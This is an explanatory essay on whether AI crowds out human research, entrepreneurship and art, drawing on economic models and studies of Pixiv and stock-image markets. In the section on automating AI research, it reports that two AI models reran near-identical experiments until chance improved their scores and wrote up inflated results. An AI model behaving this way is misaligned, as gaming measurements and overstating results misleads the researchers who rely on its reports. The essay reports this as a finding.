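# Would AI Crowd Out Human Science, Enterprise and Art? The Mechanisms and the Evidence

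## What crowding out means and how human contribution is counted

Economists say that one activity crowds out another when more of the first leads to less of the second. Artificial intelligence (AI) crowds out human activity when people do less than they otherwise would have because machines do the same kind of work. The worry extends to scientists, business founders and artists, whose fields now include work by generative AI systems, which produce text, images, music, computer code or mathematical proofs on request.

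As of December 2026, the strongest of these systems write and run software, analyse data, draft papers and complete long mathematical arguments, and they have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Others generate illustrations, songs and book-length texts from written descriptions. It is less clear how far AI systems also choose what to work on. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) reviewed recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They found that AI was most directly changing how problems are solved, and left open whether it would much affect how they are formulated.

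### The older meaning and the claim about AI

Economists mostly use "crowding out" to mean government borrowing that displaces private investment. According to the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), the government borrows savings that would otherwise have financed private projects, which raises interest rates. A new factory then has to earn more to be worth building, so firms build fewer. CBO estimates that a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate on ten-year government debt lowers private investment by 4.6% a year.

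*Crowding Out and Its Critics* (Carlson and Spencer, 1975) calls crowding out complete when a dollar of government demand displaces a dollar of private demand, partial when it displaces less, and "over" crowding out when it displaces more. Crowding out can also work through expectations. The paper cites a 1936 passage in which John Maynard Keynes acknowledged that a public programme might damage business confidence and so hold back other investment. An illustrator who gives up after hearing of an image generator, before losing any commissions to it, would be a similar case.

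Crowding out can also be one of several effects on the same activity. The Congressional Budget Office projected that the 2025 US tax and spending law would raise private investment on net, even though the extra borrowing by itself would lower it. AI could likewise drive people out of an activity through one mechanism and draw them in through another. Economists call the second effect crowding in.

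The claim that AI would crowd out human science, enterprise and art has four steps: machines perform a task that people used to perform, people lose a reason or the means to do it, fewer people do it or each does less, and human contribution falls. Each step needs its own evidence because it may not happen even if the earlier ones do.

One form of crowding out is the loss of a reason to do the work. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) lists what artists get from posting on Pixiv, a large Japanese site for anime and manga art: income from paid subscriptions, paid requests for particular pictures, and encouragement from bookmarks and kind comments. A machine could take away the income and leave the encouragement, or the reverse. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) considers a future in which machines become so cheap and capable that human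 expertise loses all its economic value. Whole professions would then lose their pay, though people would still have other reasons to practise them.

The machines don't have to be better, either. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that books containing AI text sold relatively little on average, but there were so many of them that they took revenue from other self-published titles on Amazon. In American copyright cases, "crowded out" refers to lost sales of this kind. Lost sales get only as far as the second link in the chain, because a novelist who sells fewer books may still write as many.

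Most of the steps in this chain have occurred at least once, with immigrant mathematicians in the place of AI. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* compares what Americans published after 1992 with what their earlier careers would have predicted. Those whose research overlapped most with Soviet work published far less than predicted. They moved more often to weaker institutions, many stopped publishing early, and they became less likely to write a highly influential paper. A 2012 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) attributes this to a relatively fixed number of research jobs and increased competition for space in journals. The immigrants' work made up for the lost American output,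 but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total output of mathematics.

If the newcomers had been machines, the same figures would show human contribution falling while the total stayed roughly the same. The comparison is weaker for academic jobs, since an AI system does not need a professorship. It is closer for journal space, referees' time and readers' attention, which remain scarce whether people or machines write the papers.

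### Four quantities

People who disagree about whether AI is reducing human work may have different quantities in mind. Participation is the number of people who take up an activity or stay in it. Effort per person is the time each participant spends on it. Human output, or human contribution, is the amount of new work that people produce. Human share is the fraction of all new work, human and machine, that people produce.

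Suppose that people write 100 papers in a year and machines write none. Some years later, people write 110 and machines write 890. The human share has fallen from 100% to 11%, while the human contribution, counted in papers, has risen by 10%. Neither figure shows how many people did research or how long they worked. The 100 papers might have come from 50 people who each spent 1,000 hours writing two, and the 110 from 44 people who, with better tools, each spent 750 hours writing two and a half.

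| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation (people) | 50 | 44 | −12% |
| Effort per person (hours) | 1,000 | 750 | −25% |
| Human output (papers) | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Machine output (papers) | 0 | 890 | |
| Human share | 100% | 11% | −89 points |

Human output can also fall while the human share stays high. If discouragement cut human output from 100 papers to 80 and machines wrote only 5, the human share would still be 94%. In the image market that the researchers Goldberg and Lam studied, the number of images for sale soared after generative AI arrived while the number made by people fell dramatically, according to Stanford's business school.

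All of these measures are counts, so they give a routine paper the same weight as a landmark one. A simple count of publications would not show the American mathematicians' loss of highly influential papers.

### Two reasons to care

Which quantity matters depends on the worry. If the worry is about the stock of knowledge and culture, human work is valuable for what it adds, and a fall in it does harm only if machines fail to make up the loss or make it up with something narrower or less reliable. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* describes research in which scientists who adopt AI publish three times more papers while the range of topics under study shrinks by nearly 5%. *Borrowed expertise*, from the American think tank Brookings, raises the danger that the economy will come to depend on a small group of experts "whose replacement is no longer being produced". Output could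 grow for years before that loss became visible.

The other worry is that people would lose work that is good for them to do. Doing research, building a firm or drawing can be part of a good life, whatever the results are worth to anyone else. In *A Place for Human Talent in the AI Age*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Tavares (2025) contrasts gains in productivity and access to learning with a weaker sense of ownership over one's work. On this view, the relevant measures are participation and effort, because record total output doesn't make up for what someone loses by stopping. If a machine found a cure and left the field's researchers with nothing to do, they would be worse off in this respect even though medicine had benefited greatly.

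### Work that people and machines do together

The example of the 100 papers treated each paper as either human or machine work. Suppose instead that people wrote 60 of the later 1,000 papers without AI, machines wrote 540 without people, and the two produced 400 together. If joint papers count as human, the human contribution has risen from 100 to 460. If only unaided papers count, it has fallen to 60. If joint papers are split evenly, it has risen to 260. Whether human contribution rose or fell therefore depends on the counting rule, and none of these rules takes into account what people did on the joint papers.

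Tian and Narayanan argue that a percentage for the human contribution to a paper has no stable meaning unless whoever reports it specifies what it measures, because time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can give very different answers. For example, a short lemma from a machine may remove the main obstacle to a theorem. The human and machine contributions also depend on each other, as when a human reformulates the problem in a way that makes the machine's lemma possible, and the lemma makes the rest of the human proof possible.

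*Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), a mathematics paper produced with Google's Co-Scientist system, shows why human contribution is hard to count. The paper studies how large certain subsets of a finite group can be, a question that its first author had posted on MathOverflow in September 2025 without getting an answer. People chose the problem, broke it into manageable parts, rejected wrong suggestions, supplied missing hypotheses and wrote the final text. Co-Scientist generated the reduction on which the main results rest, along with exact formulas for several families of groups. The question would probably not have come up without the people, and the answer might have taken a good deal longer without the system, though the unanswered post is only weak evidence of that. If contribution means the work that exists because of a contributor, the whole paper counts for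 the people and also for the system, so the two contributions add up to more than one paper.

Tian and Narayanan prefer to record separately what AI did in formulating the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) classifies work by the degree of human intervention, on six levels that run from AI as an ordinary computing tool to a system that identifies important problems and pursues them with no human part in the discovery. Either scheme could be used to count the papers in each class, which is more honest than reporting a single split. Those counts don't add up to a total for human contribution, so anyone who wants one still has to pick a rule and state it.

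Human creators are sometimes easier to distinguish from AI users on art platforms. Kim and colleagues count Pixiv creators as human if they upload no AI-generated content, which they identify using a label that creators attach to their own posts and Pixiv checks with a detection algorithm. This definition works on Pixiv because fewer than 0.5% of the creators who were active before the AI launch adopted AI. The same rule would leave very few people to study in a field where most use AI for something.

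### Reduced compared with what?

Crowding out is defined relative to what people would have done without AI. Suppose human output rises from 100 papers to 110, but larger universities and budgets would otherwise have brought it to 120. AI has then reduced human output by ten papers. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) similarly states the effects of a law as changes from a baseline forecast. Nobody can observe the world without AI, so researchers need a stand-in for it, and last year's figure is a poor one because so much else changes in a year.

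A similar group that AI affected less is often a better stand-in. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the less exposed group from the change in the exposed group. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe it as the most widely used design in economics for inferring causes from observational (non-experimental) data.

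Suppose that artists whose style image generators imitate well go from 10 uploads a month to 8.5, while artists whose style the generators imitate badly go from 10 to 9.5. The estimated effect is

(8.5 − 10) − (9.5 − 10) = −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.

The method attributes half an upload of the decline to whatever affected everyone, such as a slow season or a change to the website, and the remaining one upload to AI. By this estimate, the exposed artists would have made 9.5 uploads without AI, so AI reduced their output by a little over a tenth.

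Kim and colleagues apply the design to Pixiv, with illustrators as the exposed group and comic artists as the comparison. NovelAI, a generator aimed at anime art, launched in October 2022. The next month, AI-generated posts made up about 22% of illustrations but only 4% of comics. A comic character has to look the same from one panel to the next, and the generator's randomness makes that difficult.

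The comparison depends on the assumption of parallel trends, meaning that without AI the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Wang and colleagues call this assumption fundamentally untestable because it concerns events that never took place. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand, which is useful but cannot show that they would have continued to do so.

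An example from Wang and colleagues shows that this check can change the conclusion. They compared US counties in states that raised their minimum wage in 2007 with counties in states that had kept to the federal minimum. The simple calculation gives a 2.77% fall in teenage employment. But the same calculation for 2006, before the increase, already shows a 3.9% gap opening between the two groups. Similarly, if the exposed artists had been losing an upload relative to the others in the year before the generator appeared, their estimated loss of one upload might be the continuation of an earlier trend.

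The comparison also understates the loss if AI caused part of the half-upload decline among the less exposed artists. The true loss among the exposed artists would then be more than one upload. A study that follows only artists who were already active will miss the people AI deterred from starting and the people it prompted to start.

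## When machines replace people and when they make them more valuable

Cheaper machine input can lower the need for a person's work or make that work more valuable. Economists call the machine a substitute in the first case and a complement in the second. An image generator is a substitute for an illustrator when it takes commissions from her. A program that proposes hundreds of plausible drug molecules is a complement to chemists when it leaves a laboratory short of people to test them. A standard formula in economics shows when cheaper machines raise people's pay and when they lower it.

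### Two inputs and one product

Let A be the amount of machine input, H the amount of human input and Y the output that the two produce together:

Y = [a·A^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much machine input matters to the product, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If machine input becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, a producer minimizing costs will use about σ% more of it per hour of human work. σ is very high for two translators who can cover each other's shifts and near zero for a pianist and a piano.

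The human marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of human work, and here it equals (1 − a)·(Y/H)^(1/σ). More machine input raises Y, so at any finite σ it also makes an hour of human work more productive. Pay can still fall, because a larger output usually sells at a lower price. How much lower depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε: when the price drops by 1%, buyers take about ε% more. The price is then proportional to Y^(−1/ε). If employers compete for workers, pay equals the price times the marginal product:

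human pay ∝ Y^(1/σ − 1/ε) · H^(−1/σ)

With H fixed, more machine input raises pay when ε exceeds σ and lowers it when ε is smaller. In other words, people gain if buyers respond more strongly to a cheaper product than producers respond to cheaper machines.

For a worked example, set a = 0.5 and H = 1, and let machine input rise from 1 to 9.

| | Before (A = 1) | After (A = 9), σ = 2 | After (A = 9), σ = 0.5 |
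|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Human marginal product | 0.5 | 1 | 1.62 |
| Labour share | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| Human pay if ε = 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.40 |
| Human pay if ε = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| Human pay if ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |

At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and output becomes (0.5·3 + 0.5·1)² = 4. An hour of human work now yields twice as much. If ε is 2, the price halves and pay for the hour stays at 0.5. If ε is 0.5, the price falls to a sixteenth of what it was and pay falls to 0.0625. Novels may be closer to ε = 0.5, since readers who already lack the time for the books they own won't read four times as many just because books are cheaper. A funding agency with a fixed budget for results corresponds to ε = 1, and it would pay 0.25 for the same human work, half the earlier amount.

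At σ = 0.5, multiplying the machine input by nine less than doubles output, because the fixed amount of human work limits it. The labour share, the part of income paid for people's work, rises to 90%.

The labour share is a poor guide to whether people are better off. With σ = 2 and ε = 4, the share halves while pay rises by 41%. It is also hard to measure, especially where much of the work is unpaid.

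### Whole tasks, new tasks and bottlenecks

In the example, machines became more plentiful but kept the same role. New technology often takes over whole tasks that only people could do before, which economists call task displacement. Raising the weight a in the formula represents this crudely. If a goes from 0.5 to 0.8, with σ = 2 and A = 9, output rises from 4 to 6.76 but the human marginal product falls from 1 to 0.52. Pay then falls no matter how strongly buyers respond to the lower price, and the labour share drops from 25% to under 8%.

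Displacement of this kind has happened before. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that industrial robots substantially disrupted local labour markets and later attributed a material share of US wage inequality to task displacement. New tasks for people have the opposite effect and lower a. The same paper describes new work as historically important but not automatic. Directing a team of AI agents, for example, is a new task, but it will support human pay only while people do it better than machines.

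AI also leaves some tasks to people, and those tasks can become bottlenecks for the rest. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how far AI can speed up a research field. The speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

If a project takes people 100 hours and AI can do 80 hours' worth of the tasks ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours with AI, a 3.6-fold speed-up. Making the AI another ten times faster cuts the total only to 20.8 hours, a 4.8-fold speed-up. Giving the original AI ten more hours' worth of tasks instead cuts it to 19 hours, a 5.3-fold speed-up. Jones calls the gain from better AI the "marginal returns to intelligence", and in this example they shrink quickly because people still have to do their 20 hours of work.

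Those 20 hours are now the scarce part of the project. Each project needs a fifth of the human time it used to, so researchers as a group will have more work only if demand increases the number of projects more than fivefold.

Bottlenecks are weaker where extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. A programmer can often replace careful design with thousands of automated tests, but predicting a thousand more drugs doesn't replace a clinical trial. Hall likewise reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that scientists surveyed by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found AI less useful in the lab.

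### Which research tasks still need people

AI companies have begun to publish figures on automating their own research. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, includes a measure of how much of this work AI performs in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous). Epoch AI has rated more than sixty AI research tasks on this scale.

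According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but ran none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents. Claude then looked into how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated Claude's part in it. These figures could therefore be too high if Claude tends to overrate its own part.

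Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though AI was automating some components while people remained involved. This need not contradict Anthropic's 26%, because AI can lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the whole if the tasks left to people determine how long it takes.

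In an interview in late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). His account is hard to reconcile with October's finding unless AI was speeding up parts of the work without yet changing the overall pace, or the situation changed within weeks.

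METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

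AI systems did worse when they had to come up with the idea as well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Their methods were compared with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

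Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look stronger than they were. Researchers therefore had to check everything by hand. Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data but still didn't fully match it. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck too.

Other tests of open-ended work had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its office and none met its standard for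 employees. All of these tests are small, and Epoch AI's covers a single invention, but in each of them work without a ready-made measure of success still needed people in 2026.

In everyday programming, people and AI complement each other. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. But experts may also bring tasks that suit long instructions, so this doesn't prove that expertise was the cause.

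A randomised pilot avoids that problem, though it makes a different comparison, between a newer model and an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people a model and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Better AI made their time more productive, as the formula predicts, but the 1.8-fold speed-up doesn't show how much of the result depended on having a person there.

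People's lead in deciding what to do may also be shrinking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If machines take over planning as they have been taking over execution, researchers will lose the tasks that now make them more valuable.

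### If computing could do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what would happen if no task were out of reach. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing resources, or compute. In each task, the total work done is

human work + compute/α

where α is the amount of compute that reproduces one unit of human work. People and compute are perfect substitutes within a task, so σ is infinite there. This caps human pay. If the compute that reproduces an hour of statistical analysis rents for $3, a buyer who cares only about the analysis won't pay a person more than $3.

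Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows in proportion to compute. Wages converge to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income converges to zero. When Restrepo extends the model to science, the growth of compute also sets the pace of technological progress, which would otherwise depend on human population growth.

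Pay can hold steady even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. If 100 people each produce one unit and compute does the work of another 100, people receive half of the income. If the compute grows until it does the work of 9,900 people, their share falls to 1%, although each of them still earns one unit. In Restrepo's model, too, total wages stay at or above their level before AGI, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes. But people whose skills take little compute to reproduce can still suffer large losses.

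*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) describes these as predictions about a world with AGI and abundant computing resources. Jones's model applies to AI that does only some research tasks, so the predictions and the model can both be right about different periods. They disagree about whether the last bottlenecks will ever be removed. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks that are essential to growth, which might include hands-on laboratory work. Human labour can persist when compute is limited because these tasks are very expensive to automate, and it persists even with unlimited compute if at least one of them is impossible to automate.

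*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that the lasting bottleneck is human verification, the work of checking what machines have done, and that its cost limits growth more than the cost of automation does. It says that AI agents working without enough oversight produce "counterfeit utility", output that looks valuable but isn't. If so, people would be needed to direct machines, check their work and take responsibility for it.

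The models' inflated write-ups in Epoch AI's test fit this account well. But in Restrepo's terms verification is one more task, and the dispute is over whether compute can do it. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated monitors for dangerous behaviour already flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further inspection, and about 50 go on to human reviewers. Deciding whether a research finding is true is a different problem, but the ratio makes it hard to assume that verification will keep many people busy.

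### The comparative-advantage reply

A common reply is that people will have useful work even if machines are better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, introduce this argument with the analogy that AGI is to humans as humans are to ants. Even a vastly superior AGI has opportunity costs, because whatever it uses for one task is unavailable for another, so it could gain by leaving some tasks to weaker workers. They suggest that Restrepo's paper can be read as a formal version of this idea.

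A person can add to total output even when a machine is better at every task. Suppose one unit of compute can produce 10 data analyses or 20 drawings in an hour, while an illustrator can produce one analysis or eight drawings. In the time each takes to make a drawing, the machine could do half an analysis and the illustrator only an eighth of one, so the two produce more in total if she draws and the machine does the analyses.

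Her pay depends on the price of compute. If a unit rents for $200 an hour because other users badly want it, a machine-made drawing costs $10 and she can earn up to $80 an hour. If it rents for $2, the drawing costs 10 cents and she can earn at most 80 cents an hour. Her comparative advantage in drawing is the same in both cases. Comparative advantage therefore protects people's livelihoods only while compute stays scarce relative to its uses.

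Comparative advantage is also little help in predicting which work people will keep. A mathematician's comparative advantage may be in childcare. Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggests that many of the things people now do for a living "may never be automated" because growth doesn't depend on them and compute will go to bottleneck work instead. On that account, scientific research looks exposed to automation because progress depends on it, while parts of the arts might be left to people because growth doesn't require them.

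### Who takes part

Low pay doesn't by itself end an activity, because people also work for other reasons. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* lists identity, social connection, status and the formation of skills among the things that work provides. A simple condition groups the reasons into three. A person takes part in an activity if

pay + enjoyment + recognition > best alternative

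with every term measured as the amount of money the person would accept in its place. The best alternative includes whatever enjoyment and recognition it would bring. For the founder of a firm, pay means the expected return after allowing for the chance of failure.

An illustrator might get $30,000 a year in pay, enjoyment worth $15,000 and recognition worth $10,000. She stays because the total of $55,000 is more than her best alternative, which is worth $50,000. If AI reduces her pay by $10,000, she leaves. A hobbyist might get the same enjoyment and recognition but no pay, for a total of $25,000, and could spend his evenings on something else worth $20,000. If machine-made pictures become so common that his recognition is worth only $4,000, he stops, even though he has lost no income. If a tool also does the tedious colouring for him and raises his enjoyment to $22,000, he continues.

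How many people leave a field depends on how many were already close to indifferent between staying and leaving, so the same loss of pay can cause many people to leave one field but few to leave another. The terms can also affect one another, as when a paid commission brings recognition.

When people leave, pay rises for those who remain because human work becomes scarcer, but it may recover only slightly. In the worked example with σ = 2 and ε = 0.5, pay fell from 0.5 to 0.0625. If three quarters of the human work then disappeared and machine input stayed at 9, pay would rise only to about 0.19. About 94% of the human work would have to disappear before pay returned to 0.5. Where compute fully replaces people, departures don't raise pay above the cap.

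AI can also change the right-hand side of the condition, the value of the person's best alternative. If AI cuts the value of the illustrator's from $50,000 to $40,000, she will keep drawing even after losing $10,000 of her pay. A study of illustrators alone would show that AI had lowered their income and driven few of them out, but it could easily miss that they stayed because their alternatives had become worse too.

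## Lost buyers and viewers: illustrators and stock images after image generators

Artists who don't use image generators can still lose work to them. Most of the professionals surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) strongly disliked generative AI and chose not to use it, but some clients sent them AI-generated pictures to work from. Other clients stop commissioning work altogether. According to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*, 58% of the photographers who answered a trade association's survey had lost jobs to generative AI, though those who had lost work may have been more likely to answer.

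Cheap pictures also compete for viewers' time. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models this with a short formula. If p people are interested in a kind of picture and a site holds q pictures of that kind, then

likes per picture = (p/q)^α

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pictures compete for the same viewers. With α at 0.5, doubling the number of pictures raises the total number of likes by 41% but cuts the likes for each picture by 29%. The site gains, while an artist who posts exactly as before loses. If likes lead to sales or subscriptions, her next picture will also earn less, though it takes her just as many hours to draw. Both pay and recognition then fall in the condition that decides whether she keeps going.

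PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that people uploaded more than 300 million AI images to Adobe's marketplace in three years. Photographers took 20 years to upload as many photos.

### Pixiv after NovelAI

The most complete evidence on artists who don't use AI comes from Pixiv, the Japanese art site. Kim and colleagues collected about 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023. They followed roughly 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before 3 October 2022, when NovelAI launched its image generator at prices from $10 a month.

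Illustrators who joined after the launch produced about 90% of the site's AI-generated posts, which soon made up 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics. Those who mainly used AI posted about 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Because so few established creators switched to AI, the study mostly shows what happened to people who kept working without it.

After the launch, illustrators cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists. For the average illustrator, that is about one fewer post every six months. The most productive 1%, who had posted more than 12 times a month, cut back by about 15%, and the rest of the more productive half by 7% to 10%. The less productive half increased their uploads by 7%. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches or details, a use that Pixiv's AI label may not capture. If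 so, some of the extra posts were made partly with AI.

Bookmarks, which Pixiv users make to add pictures to their personal collections, fell much more than uploads did. Human-made illustrations received 28.5% to 32.4% fewer new bookmarks a month, relative to comics. The number of AI posts alone doesn't explain a drop of that size. If viewers had made as many bookmarks as before and spread them evenly over all new posts, human illustrators would have lost 22% and human comic artists 4%, a relative loss of about 19%. Viewers may also have spent less time on illustrations overall, or AI users' frequent posting may have pushed other pictures down the search results.

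Most Pixiv artists draw characters from existing games and comics, so Kim and colleagues tested for direct competition by comparing franchises. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the video game Genshin Impact and close to zero for the comic Detective Conan. A ratio 0.5 higher was associated with a further drop of about 45% in bookmarks per illustration and about 7% in uploads. The link with bookmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for the link with uploads is weaker (p = 0.075, where researchers usually want less than 0.05). The study therefore gives stronger evidence that AI illustrations drew viewers away from artists than that this loss led artists to post less.

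Some illustrators moved to other subjects. The 15% whose tags (the labels that help viewers find a picture) were most common on AI posts began to use the most AI-heavy tags less. Those tags had made up about a fifth of the tags they used before the launch, and the share then fell by two or three percentage points. The illustrators whose franchises attracted the most AI posts began to draw from more franchises, as when someone who had drawn only Pokémon characters adds characters from Naruto. The increase was small, equal to one extra franchise a month for every 17 artists.

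### Are comic artists a fair comparison?

Uploads by illustrators and comic artists moved together in the eight months before the launch, which supports the comparison, but bookmarks diverged in the last two of those months. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the hundredth Comic Market, an unusually large fair for self-published work in August 2022, because comic artists may have posted more before it to advertise.

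Comic artists were partly exposed to AI too, since about a fifth of them also posted many illustrations. If AI discouraged those artists as well, the true loss among illustrators is larger than 10.1%. But if viewers who tired of AI illustrations turned to comics and encouraged comic artists to post more, the true loss is smaller.

The choice of comparison matters most for commercial creators, whose posts mostly link to sites where artists sell work. Kim and colleagues report that uploads fell 14.3% for commercial illustrators and 9.4% for other illustrators, and conclude that AI discouraged commercial artists more. But in the same regression, commercial illustrators increased their uploads by about 6% relative to other illustrators. This was a smaller rise than that of commercial comic artists, who increased theirs by about 12% relative to other comic artists. The 14.3% is a good estimate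 only if commercial illustrators would have matched that 12% rise without AI. The estimate is too high if the return of large fairs after the pandemic gave comic sellers a special reason to post.

The study is also better at detecting artists who slowed down than artists who quit. Creators leave the data after their last post, so someone who quit in December 2022 is missing from January on instead of being counted as posting nothing. The main analysis also leaves out newcomers. Nearly 110,000 illustrators who did not mainly use AI joined Pixiv in the six months after the launch, but Kim and colleagues don't estimate how many would have joined without NovelAI.

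Artists who upload less to Pixiv may not be drawing less. The data cover only Pixiv, and many of its artists also sell subscriptions on Patreon or take paid requests on other sites. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, followed artists from one site to another. DeviantArt, a large American art site, launched its own image generator in November 2022 and at first included every artwork on the site in the training data by default. It reversed the default after two days, but many artists stayed angry. Digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21% fewer works there, relative to people who make jewellery, dolls and other crafts.

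Lin also examined 1,467 artists who had professional Instagram accounts. Digital artists in this group published 24% fewer works on DeviantArt but only 6% fewer on Instagram, a drop too small to distinguish from no change. Lin concludes that they were withholding work from DeviantArt but making as much as before. However, the margin of error for the Instagram estimate runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%, so they may also have made somewhat less.

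Lin's finding also doesn't show what happened on Pixiv. DeviantArt's artists objected to how one site had treated their work and could respond by posting elsewhere, whereas Pixiv's illustrators faced competition from cheap AI pictures, which they would meet on other sites too.

### A marketplace that let AI images in

Stock image sites license pictures to businesses and journalists, so their data cover sales as well as uploads. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest. The site announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. For copyright reasons, the site banned AI images of real brands, such as Starbucks or Tesla. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 branded ones, treating each term as a small market.

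These are the changes in ordinary markets relative to branded ones, from the seventh month after the announcement:

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | −20% |
| Artists contributing per month | +89% | −22% |
| Sales | +48% | −32% |
| Variety within a market | +6% | −4% |

The paper's introduction gives smaller increases for new images (78%) and sales (39%) because those figures are the regression's logarithmic coefficients written directly as percentages. It gives a much larger rise in variety (28% to 35%, depending on how similarity is measured). The 6% here is the main regression's estimate as a percentage of the average level of variety.

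The site charges the same price for every image, so AI pictures couldn't push prices down, but they did reduce the chance of a sale. Before the change, about 24% of new images in ordinary markets sold. That chance then fell by 5.6 percentage points for images made without AI. In Goldberg and Lam's example, an artist earns $1 a month for each image a customer uses, so the expected monthly income from one new picture would drop from 24 cents to about 18. A photographer's costs for models and travel would stay the same.

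The 48% growth in total sales is less certain. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that every sale happened in the month of publication. When they instead spread sales over time, using delays observed in a smaller sample, the increase shrank to 13%. Buyers may therefore have gained less than the 48% figure suggests, but the estimated loss to human artists barely changed, with sales of images made without AI falling by 34%.

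The quality of new images didn't fall. Goldberg and Lam trained a model to predict from an image's features whether buyers would have wanted it before AI arrived, and new images scored slightly higher after the change. New images made without AI also scored higher, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that weaker artists were leaving. AI images covered subjects and styles that earlier contributors hadn't, while human work became a little less varied. These results are mostly good news for someone who cares only about which pictures are available, but the artists who left still lost something.

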